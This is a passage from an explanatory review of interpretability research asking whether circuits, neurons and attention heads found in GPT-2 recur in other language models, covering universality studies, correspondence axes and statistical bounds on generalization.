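| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 15.4 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 25.8 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Bhardia and colleagues found similar circuits in the four Qwen models. In Qwen2.5 3B, head 20.12 feeds heads 24.5 and 24.7. Each of these two heads mainly drives a different neuron, one promoting "Yes" and the other "No". Qwen3 1.7B has a similar branching structure, with head 15.9 feeding two heads in layer 17.

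They also tested whether the main heads affect the answer. They found the direction along which a head's output varied most and added or subtracted a multiple of it while the model ran. The preference for "Yes" or "No" shifted roughly in proportion to that multiple, and in many cases the answer flipped.

Bhardia and colleagues describe the signal in Llama and Gemma differently, as spread across many heads and present earlier in the network. Gemma's head scores support this, since none is above 0.09, but Llama's don't. Llama's top head scores more than twice as high as the next one, a clearer lead than in Qwen2.5 7B, where the researchers count the circuit as localized.

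The argument that Llama differs therefore depends mainly on the layer at which "Yes" and "No" prompts separate. Bhardia and colleagues projected each layer's input onto the two directions in which it varied most. In the Qwen models, the prompts separated only after the layer containing the main heads. In Llama they separated by layer 13, two layers before the main head, and in Gemma they began to separate around layer 18, seven layers before the main head. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the main heads create the signal in Qwen and only amplify it in the other two families.

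This test can miss a signal that is already present. If the answer is encoded in a direction with little variation, the two groups of prompts will overlap on the plot even though later layers can distinguish them. The Qwen heads also depend on an earlier head, 20.12 in the 3B model, which must be passing them useful information. A classifier trained to separate the two groups at each layer would be a better test of when the answer first appears.

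Differences in instruction tuning and tokenization could also affect the result. Only the Llama and Gemma models are labelled as instruction-tuned. The second number starts four tokens after the first in Llama but six tokens after it in Qwen and Gemma, so Llama appears to split a four-digit number into two tokens, while the others use one token per digit. This tokenization difference could change how early Llama can compare the numbers, but it can't explain the result for Gemma.

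These findings are evidence that the algorithm varies between families, but they don't show whether GPT-2's circuit transfers, because Bhardia and colleagues didn't test GPT-2 and their prompt requires a different computation. In the year task, the prompt contains one number, and the model has to raise the scores of every valid ending, which can be dozens of tokens. In their task, the prompt contains both numbers, and the model has to compare them and answer with one of two words. They chose this format because they wanted a circuit that gives a yes-or-no answer and depends less on copying patterns from the text.

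The two tasks also depend on different digits. In GPT-2's prompts, the century is always the same, so only the last two digits matter. If Bhardia and colleagues drew their four-digit numbers uniformly at random, the first digits differ in eight pairs out of nine. A model that compared only the first digits and guessed the rest would be right 94% of the time. The models they tested do better than this, but the average patching scores mostly describe the easy pairs, whose first digits differ. Changing the first digit clearly affected these models' answers.

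A Qwen model could therefore use heads to answer "Is 1923 > 1987?" and still use late MLPs to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". To test GPT-2's circuit directly, researchers would have to give Qwen, Llama and Gemma the year sentences and patch both heads and MLPs. The models' tokenizers would complicate this test. A model that splits numbers into single digits has to predict the tens digit, such as "3" or "4", before the final digit, while GPT-2 predicts both at once.

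## Neurons, attention heads and features matched between models

A head that matters in GPT-2 may have no counterpart in Llama because the two models differ in design or training text. But the head might also disappear if someone retrained GPT-2 with a different random seed, in which case its absence from Llama is little evidence about the effects of design or training text. Retrained copies of GPT-2 therefore serve as the baseline, and only differences larger than those between copies need a further explanation.

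The universality hypothesis, that different models learn the same features and circuits, is most likely to hold between separately trained copies of one model, because they share a design and training data. If two copies of GPT-2 don't learn the same features and circuits, GPT-2 and Qwen are unlikely to.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two versions of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality means models trained in similar ways all learn the same features and circuits. Weak universality means they follow the same principles, but each model implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way.

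### Group operations

Chughtai and colleagues tested both versions on networks small enough to understand almost completely. One task amounts to adding hours on a 113-hour clock. An ordinary 12-hour clock illustrates the method they found in the networks.

The network represents each number as a rotation. If an hour is 30 degrees, 5 is 150 degrees and 9 is 270. Together they make 420 degrees, which is the same as 60, or 2 o'clock. But an hour could also be 150 degrees. Then 5 comes to 30 degrees (after two full turns) and 9 to 270, which makes 300 in total, and 300 degrees is again 2 o'clock. For inputs a and b on a clock with n hours, the score of a possible answer c is:

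- score(c) = 2 cos(2πk(a + b − c) / n)

The score is highest when c is the correct sum. The whole number k sets the angle for one hour, which is 30 degrees when k = 1 and 150 degrees when k = 5. A network can use several values of k and add their scores.

The same idea works for any group, which is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Matrices take the place of rotations, and mathematicians have a complete list of the basic sets of matrices for each group. This list let researchers compare what a network learned with everything it could have learned.

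Chughtai and colleagues trained two kinds of network on seven groups, with four seeds each, and concluded that all of them used this algorithm. But 50 networks trained on rearrangements of five objects differed in which sets of matrices they used and how many. Most used two of the six available sets, often the same two, and none used the largest. This supports weak universality but not strong universality. Someone who had studied only one of these networks would have found the general method, along with details that other networks lack.

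Even the general method is in dispute. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment for five and six objects and found a different algorithm. In their account, many neurons check a simple fact about the result, such as whether object 1 ends up in fifth place. Each such neuron adds one number for the first rearrangement to another for the second, and the sum is zero exactly when the object ends up there. For five objects, 25 such facts are enough to identify any result.

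Stander and colleagues report that it took extensive effort to understand why two teams had interpreted the same kind of network very differently. So when two studies describe different algorithms in GPT-2 and Llama, the models may differ, or the researchers may have described the same computation in two ways.

### Universal neurons in copies of GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for strong universality in single neurons. They ran 100 million tokens of text through GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, using five versions of each that the Stanford project had trained from different seeds.

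They computed the correlation between the activations of every neuron in one copy and those of every neuron in each of the other four, then kept the best match for each neuron. A correlation of 1 means two neurons' activations rise and fall together, even if one always has larger values. GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons, so each comparison of two copies involved nearly 10 billion pairs.

With so many candidates, some neurons will correlate fairly well without doing the same job. As a baseline, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, so that every new unit was a random blend of all the neurons in the layer. They then measured:

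- excess correlation = average over the four copies of (best correlation with a real neuron − best correlation with a blended unit)

Suppose a neuron's best correlation is 0.8 with real neurons and 0.2 with blends, so its excess correlation, the difference between them, is 0.6. If the correlation with blends were 0.5, the excess would be only 0.3, because much of the similarity would appear along almost any direction in the layer.

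The paper calls a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, and acknowledges that no principle determines this threshold. It reports that 1.23% of neurons were universal in GPT-2 medium, 1.26% in Pythia 160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. (It also counts 1,253 universal neurons in GPT-2 medium, which is closer to 1.3%.) A neuron that had a good match in one copy usually had one in the others too, and the matches tended to be at similar depths.

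At least 95% of the neurons therefore had no close counterpart, even though the models differed only in their random seed. A claim about a particular neuron in GPT-2 shouldn't be expected to hold even in another GPT-2 unless someone has checked.

GPT-2 small, the model that researchers study most, is the outlier among the three and is unusually reproducible, at least on this measure. Gurnee and colleagues offer one explanation, that universal neurons become rarer as models grow. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia 160M is about the same size as GPT-2 small and its share of universal neurons is less than a third as large.

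The percentages depend heavily on the threshold. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the analysis on the five copies of GPT-2 small, using 5 million tokens and saved versions from three points in training. Three quarters of the way through training, the shares were:

| Excess correlation required | Universal neurons |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11.33% |
| 0.5 | 5.71% |
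| 0.6 | 2.41% |

Moving the threshold by 0.1 roughly doubles or halves the result. The figure for 0.5 isn't directly comparable with the earlier 4.16%, because it counts matches with one other copy at a time instead of averaging over four. The neurons were fairly stable during training, since more than 80% of those that were universal at one point were still universal at the next.

Nandan and colleagues also set the outputs of universal neurons to zero, which changed the predictions substantially. They report that doing the same to all the non-universal neurons had very little effect. If so, GPT-2 small hardly needs about 94% of its neurons, which is hard to believe because removing its later MLPs leaves it unable to do the name task. The control may have covered fewer neurons than described. The result is better evidence that universal neurons matter than that the other neurons are unimportant.

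### What the universal neurons do

Most universal neurons are inactive on most text and strongly active on a few inputs, which makes them easier to interpret than the rest. Gurnee and colleagues sorted them with several hundred automatic tests, each measuring how well a simple property of the text explained the variation in a neuron's activation.

Neurons in the most common family each respond to one particular word or word fragment, and they appear mainly in the first two layers. Some respond to a single letter and, less strongly, to tokens that begin with it. Gurnee and colleagues found such neurons for 18 of the 26 letters. They think this family extends the embedding, which fits the forum commenter's guess about GPT-2's first MLP. It also fits Nandan and colleagues' finding that removing universal neurons did by far the most damage in the first layer.

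Other neurons respond to the previous token, for example when it contains a comma, or to the position in the text, regardless of the token. Others respond to grammatical properties such as plurals and negation, or to topics such as medicine, Canada or Japan. Many have near duplicates in the same model, so ablating one may have little effect.

Gurnee and colleagues also grouped neurons by their effect on the output. Prediction neurons raise the scores of a related set of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050, while suppression neurons lower them. In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons became more common after about the middle of the network, but suppression neurons outnumbered them at the very end.

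Tied embeddings could have produced this pattern, so five Pythia models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices were also checked. The pattern was largely the same in these models, which have between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters. This finding probably transferred because it concerns how many neurons of each kind a layer has, and doesn't require any particular neuron to reappear.

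### Attention heads across seeds

Attention heads are larger units than neurons, and most circuits in GPT-2 consist of them. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured how well heads can be matched between separately trained copies of a model. They trained each of 24 small designs, with two, four or eight layers, 50 times and each of two versions of GPT-2 small five times.

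For every prompt, a head produces a table of attention weights, which records how much each position attends to itself and to each earlier one. The rows and columns are positions in the prompt, so the tables of two copies are comparable even if their residual streams use different coordinates. Bali and colleagues compared the tables by cosine similarity, averaged the result over 100 prompts, and defined:

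- stability of a head = average over the other copies of its highest similarity to any head in the same layer

Taking the best match accounts for the arbitrary order of heads within a layer. Letting heads match heads in any layer raised the scores only slightly, and most best matches were still at the same depth.

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer design, the average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was about 40% to 80% of the way through, which is where the S-inhibition heads of the name circuit are in GPT-2 small. The largest model had only 12 layers, though, so the trend may not continue in a 32-layer model such as Llama 3.1 8B.

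The training recipe also affected how stable heads were. Bali and colleagues trained each design with Adam, a standard training algorithm, and with AdamW, a version that adds weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models without MLPs, while prediction quality stayed nearly the same. Layers with larger query weights also tended to be less stable, which may be why weight decay helps. Two developers could therefore train models that predict about equally well but whose heads differ greatly in how reproducible they are. A baseline for head stability measured on copies of GPT-2 may not apply to a model family with another training recipe.

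Some of the variation between layers may come from the measure. Take a prompt of n tokens, one head that always attends to the first token, and another that always attends to the current one. The first position can attend only to itself, so the two tables agree in that row and nowhere else. Their cosine similarity is:

- 1 / (√n × √n) = 1/n

Two heads with opposite attention patterns therefore score 0.2 on a prompt of five tokens but 0.02 on one of fifty. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew longer, and this drop in the minimum score could explain part of that decline.

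Similar heads within a layer cause a larger problem. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the early and late layers resemble their neighbours, while those in the middle layers are more distinct. If every head in a layer has nearly the same pattern, any head will closely match one in another copy, even if the two have different functions. Gurnee and colleagues note that heads often put all their attention on the first token, which may in effect switch them off. Any two heads in that state will look alike. The stability score doesn't subtract a baseline for this similarity. Subtracting one would probably narrow the gap in scores between the middle layers and the others.

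Bali and colleagues also found the residual stream to be more stable than the heads that write to it, which could explain how copies with different heads make similar predictions. But they measured the stream with centered kernel alignment, which compares how a whole layer arranges a set of inputs and ignores rotations. A layer can score highly even if none of its individual parts has a match, so the stream's scores aren't directly comparable with the heads' scores.

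### Entropy neurons in five model families

A component found in one model can also be found in others when researchers define it by its effect on the output. Gurnee and colleagues noticed a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium that had some of the largest weights in the model but almost no direct effect on which token scored highest. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so training should have shrunk these unless they were useful.

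They suspected that the neuron works through the final normalization. Suppose normalization rescales every vector to length 5, and the final vector is (4, 3, 0), which already has that length. The first two coordinates are the logits for "cat" and "dog", and the unembedding ignores the third. "Cat" then gets a probability of 0.73. If a neuron adds (0, 0, 12), the length becomes 13, and normalization shrinks the logits to about 1.54 and 1.15. "Cat" is still more likely than "dog", but its probability falls to about 0.60.

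Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that makes the model less confident without favouring any word. They called it an entropy neuron, because entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. They also found a neuron with nearly the opposite effect. When they fixed these neurons' activations at chosen values, a higher activation lowered the entropy in some cases, so the full mechanism may be more complicated.

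Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested whether entropy neurons in GPT-2 small act through the normalization. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average, once letting the normalization scale adjust and once holding it fixed. Holding the scale fixed made the effect on the model's loss much smaller for six entropy neurons, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. The six entropy neurons therefore act largely through the normalization.

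They also found that GPT-2 small's entropy neurons write almost entirely to about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 directions, and that those dozen have almost no effect through the unembedding.

Stolfo and colleagues looked for such neurons in other models by measuring how much of each last-layer neuron's output goes to the directions that the unembedding amplifies least, and how much of its effect passes through the normalization. In LLaMA2 7B, as in GPT-2 small, a distinct group of neurons scored highly on both measures. The results were broadly consistent in GPT-2 medium, two Pythia models, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Google's Gemma 2B.

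The analysis of LLaMA2 used the weakest 40 directions, about 1% of the total. Every matrix has a weakest 1%, so the existence of these directions proves little. The stronger evidence is that the neurons writing to these directions act through the normalization.

Entropy neurons are one of the clearest cases of a GPT-2 finding that holds in several model families. The search for them didn't require two neurons to be active on the same tokens, so differences between tokenizers couldn't interfere. The mechanism also depends only on a final normalization and an unembedding, which all these models have. However, the models may not use their entropy neurons in the same situations. Stolfo and colleagues found that these neurons lower the model's confidence when it continues repeated text, but that would need a separate test in each family.

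### Features in Pythia and Mamba

Single neurons are awkward units partly because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often use sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. For a vector h, a sparse autoencoder computes:

- f_i = ReLU(w_i · h + b_i)
- reconstruction of h = sum over i of f_i × d_i

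ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each i is a feature, f_i is how active it is, and d_i is its direction. Training reduces the difference between h and the reconstruction, and also penalizes total activity, which keeps most features at zero. Ideally, each feature then stands for one property of the text.

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) used this method to compare Pythia 160M with Mamba 130M, which isn't a transformer and has no attention heads. Each Mamba layer keeps a fixed-size state that it updates at every token, and uses a short convolution to blend the current token's vector with those of the few tokens before it. The two models share a tokenizer and training data, so the researchers could compare activations token by token.

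Researchers trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features for each layer of a Pythia model and a Mamba model. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature most correlated with it over a million tokens. To see how much of the mismatch came from architecture, they made the same comparison between two Pythia models with different seeds, and between two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model.

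| What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the autoencoders | 0.81 |
| The model's seed as well | 0.76 |
| The architecture as well (Pythia and Mamba) | 0.74 |

Most of the shortfall from 1 comes from the method, since two autoencoders for the same model reach only 0.81. Changing the seed lowers the score to 0.76, and changing the architecture lowers it only slightly further, to 0.74. Without the retrained copies, someone might have attributed the whole gap between 0.74 and 1 to Mamba's design.

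The effect of architecture may be somewhat larger than 0.02, because Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12. Each Pythia feature therefore had twice as many possible matches in Mamba as in the other Pythia model, which tends to raise the best correlation.

The best match for a Pythia feature was also usually at about the same relative depth in Mamba, which has twice as many layers as Pythia's 12. When Wang, Ge and colleagues compared neurons instead of features, they found almost no similarity between the two models.

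The best matches were mostly simple features, such as those for a single word, a punctuation mark or a digit. Features for more complex themes usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and features with correlations below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. Single-token features are weak evidence of shared computation, because both models receive the same tokens and the residual connection carries them forward. Autoencoders trained on models with random weights might find some of the same features, so a comparison with such models would show how much of the 0.74 depends on what Pythia and Mamba learned.

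### Induction without attention heads

Wang, Ge and colleagues therefore also compared a circuit. Mamba has no attention heads, but it can continue repeated sequences, as transformers do with their induction circuit. In the earlier text about Mr Dursley, the model has to predict "urs" after the second "D".

They used path patching on sequences of this form, replacing "urs" with another token in the altered version. Patching the state of layer 17 just before the second "D" lowered the score of "urs" the most. Layer 20 had a weaker effect, and the other layers had little. They then traced the information's entry into layer 17's state to the token after "urs", here "ley". There, the convolution combines "D" and "urs" and stores them together. At the second "D", the model retrieves "urs" from this record.

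A transformer's induction circuit also joins a token to the one before it and looks up the pair later, but it stores the record at "urs" itself, one position earlier than Mamba does. Wang, Ge and colleagues call Mamba's delay the "off-by-one" pattern. They don't know why it occurs, since Mamba could in principle store "urs" without the delay. They saw the same pattern in an early look at the name task.

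This is weak universality in a language model. Mamba follows the same procedure as a transformer, but a search for heads that attend to the previous token would find none. The comparison is qualitative, as the paper acknowledges, and covers one simple circuit. More complicated tasks may allow more varied solutions.

### When a match fails, and when it succeeds

The Mamba study found almost no similarity between two models' neurons but a lot between their features. A failed match may therefore mean only that the researcher compared the wrong units.

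Suppose one copy of a model has a neuron for Canada and another for Japan, which vary independently and by the same amount. A second copy has one neuron for their sum and one for their difference. It contains exactly the same information, but the best correlation for the Canada neuron is:

- 1 / √2 = 0.71

If the second copy spreads the Canada signal evenly over 100 neurons, each of which also responds to 99 other things, the best correlation with any single neuron falls to 0.1. A neuron-by-neuron search would find no match, even though a linear map could recover the signal perfectly.

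Sparse autoencoders reduce this problem, but they can also learn different directions within the same space. The title of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), a paper on how autoencoders depend on their random seed, describes this. Comparing the spaces would then be fairer than comparing individual features.

Larger units aren't always better for comparing models. A whole layer can look similar in two models because both represent the current token and its position, but this similarity doesn't show whether Llama has name-mover heads. A comparison has to use the same kind of unit that the claim describes, so testing a claim about an attention head requires comparing heads.

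A high similarity score can also mislead, especially when it is the best of thousands of candidates. It means more if it clearly exceeds what random units would reach and comes close to the score between retrained copies. Gurnee and colleagues measured the random baseline for neurons, and Wang, Ge and colleagues measured the score between retrained copies for features. If a study reports only a raw similarity of 0.7, readers cannot tell whether it meets either condition.

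Even a near-perfect correlation shows only that two units are active on the same text. A neuron in GPT-2 and one in Pythia might both respond to commas, while the GPT-2 neuron raises the score of "and" as the next word and the Pythia neuron lowers it. To find out whether they have the same effect, researchers have to change each neuron's activation and compare how the models' predictions change.

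## The risk of building a research programme on one small model

Researchers already have software, prompts and earlier results for GPT-2, so studying it further takes much less work than checking a GPT-2 finding in a second model. This convenience slows replication, and it may also influence which methods researchers keep, which questions they ask and what they count as success.

### How tools, questions and tests come to fit one model

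Researchers tend to keep a method if it gives sensible results in the first model they try, which has often been GPT-2. If nostalgebraist had first tried the logit lens on BLOOM, he would mostly have seen the input token repeated, and he might never have written about it. Some methods, possibly including the Jacobian lens, fail in GPT-2 but work in newer models, and researchers could just as easily have abandoned those.

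Once a method works on one model, people write software and tutorials that attract more users to that model. *Concrete steps to get started in transformer mechanistic interpretability*, an older guide for newcomers, suggests loading GPT-2 small in the TransformerLens library. An unofficial teaching page, *Model Selection Guide*, recommends GPT-2 small for work on sparse autoencoders because trained ones are already available. This advice is sensible for any one person, but those autoencoders exist because other people had already chosen GPT-2.

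The tools then influence which questions researchers study. Patching and the logit lens are easiest to use when the answer is one token, has one obvious alternative and comes from a single pass through the model. The choice between "Mary" and "John" meets all these conditions. GPT-2 small's limited abilities narrow the options further, and even *Model Selection Guide* recommends models with at least 2.8 billion parameters for studying factual recall. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* urges researchers to analyze problems that matter, not only toy problems that illustrate the methods.

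Research on one small model can leave out behaviour that matters today. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a late-2025 post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues that most existing techniques struggle with this behaviour, which often involves large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. A model that reasons in writing may produce thousands of tokens before its answer, choosing each one partly at random. Most experiments on GPT-2 trace a single pass through the network, so they don't extend directly to an answer that depends on thousands of passes.

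Finally, researchers judge new methods by how well they do on GPT-2. Suppose method A finds 24 of the 26 heads in the name circuit but nothing useful in Qwen or Llama, while method B finds 18 but does equally well in every family. A test on GPT-2 small would favour A. The 26-head circuit is also an imperfect reference answer, since a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads matched the model more closely. B might score lower for leaving out heads that the explanation doesn't need.

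If A wins, its developers have a reason to release more software for GPT-2, and the cycle continues. But researchers can break it. nostalgebraist himself reported within a year that the lens failed in GPT-Neo, and Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens partly in response to such failures.

Switching to a larger model doesn't by itself avoid the problem. Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them mainly by how accurately they could reconstruct a model's vectors from a few features. The autoencoders improved on this measure, but the team couldn't turn that improvement into usefulness. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and this turned out to be mostly false. The team now thinks it would have learned faster by testing the autoencoders on practical tasks.

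### The 2021 discussion of knowledge neurons

A 2021 forum discussion shows how a GPT-2 result can become support for a claim about language models in general. The discussion was about a paper on "knowledge neurons" in BERT, in which Dai and colleagues reported that a few MLP neurons store a particular fact, such as that Baku is the capital of Azerbaijan. Changing those neurons' activations made the right answer more or less likely, even when the wording of the question changed. Erasing the neurons for a whole type of fact, such as people's birthplaces, reduced the model's ability to recall such facts by roughly 40% to 60%.

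The post that opened the discussion suggested treating the MLPs as a lookup table. An MLP's first matrix would detect a pattern, such as "capital" together with "Azerbaijan", and its second would add the vector for "Baku". The post cited logit lens results as independent support, because they also suggested that a transformer's inner layers work in its embedding space. It concluded that the lookup-table view was a useful picture of how transformer-based language models work internally.

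That picture relied on neurons from BERT and lens readings from GPT-2. At about the same time, nostalgebraist found that the lens mostly failed in GPT-Neo. Even in GPT-2, the lens readings were weak evidence for a lookup table. If the lens decodes a middle-layer vector as "Baku", an MLP may have looked the word up, or an attention head may have copied it from earlier in the text.

According to the most detailed reply, the evidence from BERT was weak too. Removing about six of the model's roughly 40,000 MLP neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by only 40%, so the model evidently still contained a good deal of information about the fact.

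The neurons might also do other things. Removing them lowered the probability of other correct answers by 0.4%, although they made up only about 0.02% of all the neurons. If every further 0.02% did the same damage, removing a tenth of the neurons would leave 0.996^500, or about 13%, of the original probability. The commenter estimated an even larger drop, to a fiftieth of its original value. A model trained with dropout should cope better than that with losing a random tenth of its neurons.

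The commenter was also unconvinced by an experiment that changed a stored fact. Dai and colleagues had subtracted the old answer's embedding from the vector that a neuron adds to the stream, and added the new answer's embedding. If the neuron's activation is a, this changes the stream by a(e_new − e_old). In a model with tied embeddings, leaving out normalization and any later processing, the new answer's score then rises relative to the old one's by:

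- a(e_new − e_old) · (e_new − e_old) = a × (length of e_new − e_old)²

This is positive for any neuron with a positive activation, including one that responds only to commas. The edit could therefore work even if the neuron had never stored the fact. The commenter also found only three examples of the edit, and each changed a wrong answer into a right one to which the model likely already assigned a high probability.

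Another commenter mentioned separate research in which BERT neurons seemed to encode one clear concept in one set of texts and a completely different concept in another. Someone else couldn't see how stored facts alone could produce the range of things GPT-3 does.

The post's author later added a note calling the main sceptical reply quite reasonable. But the sceptics concentrated on BERT, and nobody in the discussion asked whether the logit lens worked outside GPT-2. One commenter cited another paper, in which the lens had made MLP outputs readable, as encouraging evidence for the lookup table.

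### The case for studying GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small allows experiments that would take far too much compute in larger models. Its 144 heads form 487,344 groups of three, while Llama 3.1 8B has about 178 million. That is slightly fewer groups in GPT-2 small than there are pairs of heads in Llama, so a researcher with enough compute to test every pair in Llama could test every group of three in GPT-2 small with a small fraction of it. Testing groups matters for circuits in which several heads back each other up, because a search that removes one head at a time can miss them.

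Researchers who study the same model can also connect their results. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, for example, turned up in both the name task and the experiments on false statements. If different teams had studied these tasks in different models, nobody could have noticed the overlap. Shared prompts and software also help researchers find mistakes, such as the ablation error that made the name circuit look better than the full model.

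A finding in one model can refute a claim about all models or prove that something is possible. For instance, GPT-2 small's backup heads show that a model can lose an important component with almost no effect on its output.

Methods developed on GPT-2 can also work in models with different circuits. Researchers use activation patching in models that share no heads with GPT-2, and the gradient method for finding circuits worked in all four models in the *MIB* benchmark. Google DeepMind similarly argues that most facts about a model far from future systems aren't directly useful, but that studying it can show which methods work. On this view, it doesn't matter much whether Llama has a head like 9.9, as long as the method that found 9.9 can find whatever Llama has instead.

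An explanation of one model sometimes holds in another. Merullo and colleagues used GPT-2 small's name circuit to predict how to repair GPT-2 medium's errors on a different task, though both models belong to the same family.

In a reply to the Alignment Forum copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader gave a more general defence of research without an obvious use, arguing that open-ended curiosity often drives important scientific contributions. The reader's examples were Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might have achieved less if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Another reader answered that the vast majority of progress comes from more incremental work. The argument from curiosity is a good reason not to demand immediate applications from research on GPT-2, but it doesn't justify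 assuming that the results apply to other models.

### Trott's five kinds of correspondence

How much another model has to resemble GPT-2 depends on what we mean by "the same circuit". Trott proposes five axes of correspondence, or ways that a component in one model can match a component in another. We can apply them to the name movers in GPT-2 small, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0.

Functional correspondence means the components do the same job, wherever they are. Name movers meet this standard in GPT-2 medium and Pythia. Trott regards functional correspondence as the minimum for calling two circuits the same.

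Positional correspondence means that components with the same function are in the same place in different models, measured either by layer number or relative to the model's depth. GPT-2 small's name movers are 75% to 83% of the way through its 12 layers. The most important ones in GPT-2 medium are in layers 15 to 18 of 24, or 63% to 75% of the way through. Their relative positions roughly match those in GPT-2 small, although their layer numbers don't. Head 4.6 in Pythia 160M, which was a name mover for part of training, doesn't fit this pattern because it is only a third of the way through the model.

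Developmental correspondence means that the components appear at a similar point in training. Trott cites earlier work in which specialized circuits start to form after about 2 to 10 billion tokens. Head 4.6 fits this range because it became a name mover after about 4 billion. Researchers can't check when components formed in the original GPT-2 because OpenAI published only the finished models, but they could check this in the Stanford copies.

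Relational correspondence concerns how a component connects to others. S-inhibition heads connect to name movers in GPT-2 medium and Pythia, as they do in GPT-2 small, so this part of the claim has transferred too.

Configurational correspondence means that components with the same function have a similar geometric arrangement, for example by occupying the same region of the space of possible weights. This is the hardest kind of correspondence to test for name movers. Heads in GPT-2 small write vectors of 768 numbers, heads in GPT-2 medium write vectors of 1,024, and even models of equal width may use coordinates that are rotated relative to each other. A fair comparison would need a property that doesn't depend on coordinates, such as how strongly a head's weights raise the score of whichever name it attends to.

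Trott considers induction heads especially promising because they match across models on every axis except the configurational one, for which he makes no such claim. He suggests that they succeed because they work directly with tokens in a way that clearly helps predict the next one, and because the same operation may extend from exact repetitions to more abstract ones. By that reasoning, a head that copies a name is more likely to recur in other models than a neuron that raises the scores of years after 1740.

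One objection is that automated tools may soon find circuits in any model so easily that nobody will need to generalize from GPT-2. Trott replies that researchers would still need a way to describe how these circuits resemble each other and to explain why they differ. Such tools would also weaken the case for studying GPT-2, since much of its appeal is that it is easy to study by hand.

### The test on 1-back heads in Pythia

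Trott used the previous-token heads in Pythia, which he calls 1-back heads, to test the developmental and positional axes. If A(i, j) is the attention that token i gives to token j in a sentence of n tokens, a head's score is:

- R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

A head that gives the previous token 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of its attention in a four-token sentence scores 0.8. Trott ran the Pythia models on sentences from ten English stories and followed the highest-scoring head in each model through training.

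In models of all four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, strong 1-back heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the training runs accounted for 95% of the variation in the highest scores. The heads' positions were less predictable, and among the nine copies of the 14M model they tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4.

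The heads also differed slightly between model sizes, appearing earlier, developing faster and reaching higher scores in larger models. The higher scores may be partly an effect of the measure, because Trott recorded only the highest-scoring head and larger models have more heads.

The training curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Any two curves that start flat, rise once and level off will correlate strongly, so these figures are weaker evidence of similarity than they look. Only a few of the 16 training stages Trott examined came after step 1,000, so the later part of each curve is coarse.

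Trott deliberately chose an easy case, studying simple heads in models that share their basic design and training data. If researchers can't establish that a finding generalizes under these conditions, they have little hope of doing so for GPT-2 and Llama. The result is therefore encouraging about timing, but it can't be used to estimate how often mechanisms recur across model families.

### How much a few models can establish

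Suppose a finding fails in an unknown share p of all language models, and researchers test it in n models drawn at random. The chance that it holds in every one is (1 − p)^n. To get a 95% upper bound on p, we find the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Models tested, all successes | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
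| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

If a finding holds in all five models tested, its failure rate across models could still be as high as 45%, because at that rate it would hold in all five about 5% of the time (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). The 45% is an upper bound, not an estimate of the failure rate. When ten models are tested, a single failure raises the bound from 26% to 39%.

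The figure for one model overstates the evidence for a typical GPT-2 finding. Researchers usually form the claim by studying GPT-2, so it was bound to hold there, and only models tested afterwards should count towards n. A finding seen only in GPT-2 therefore has an n of 0, and the data put no limit on how often it fails in other models.

The formula also assumes that the draws are independent, meaning that success in one model doesn't make success in another more likely. Models that share data and design violate this assumption. Suppose researchers test ten models, five from each of two families, and a family's data and design completely determine whether the finding holds. After the first model in a family, the other four add no information. The researchers have only two independent draws, so the bound is 78%, not 26%. Usually data and design determine only part of the result, and the correct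 bound is between these two figures.

Trott defines a model by its architecture, its initial parameters and its training data. Copies with different seeds differ only in their initial parameters. They are useful for testing whether a finding survives retraining, but five copies of GPT-2 still count as one model when testing whether the finding holds in other designs.

Models from different companies can be related too. Choe and colleagues' 17 models, for example, included DeepSeek models derived from Qwen and Llama. If a finding held in all 17, the formula would give a bound of 16%. Treating the GPT, Llama and Qwen families as three draws raises the bound to 63%. Even 63% may be too low, because developers copy each other's designs and often train on overlapping web text.

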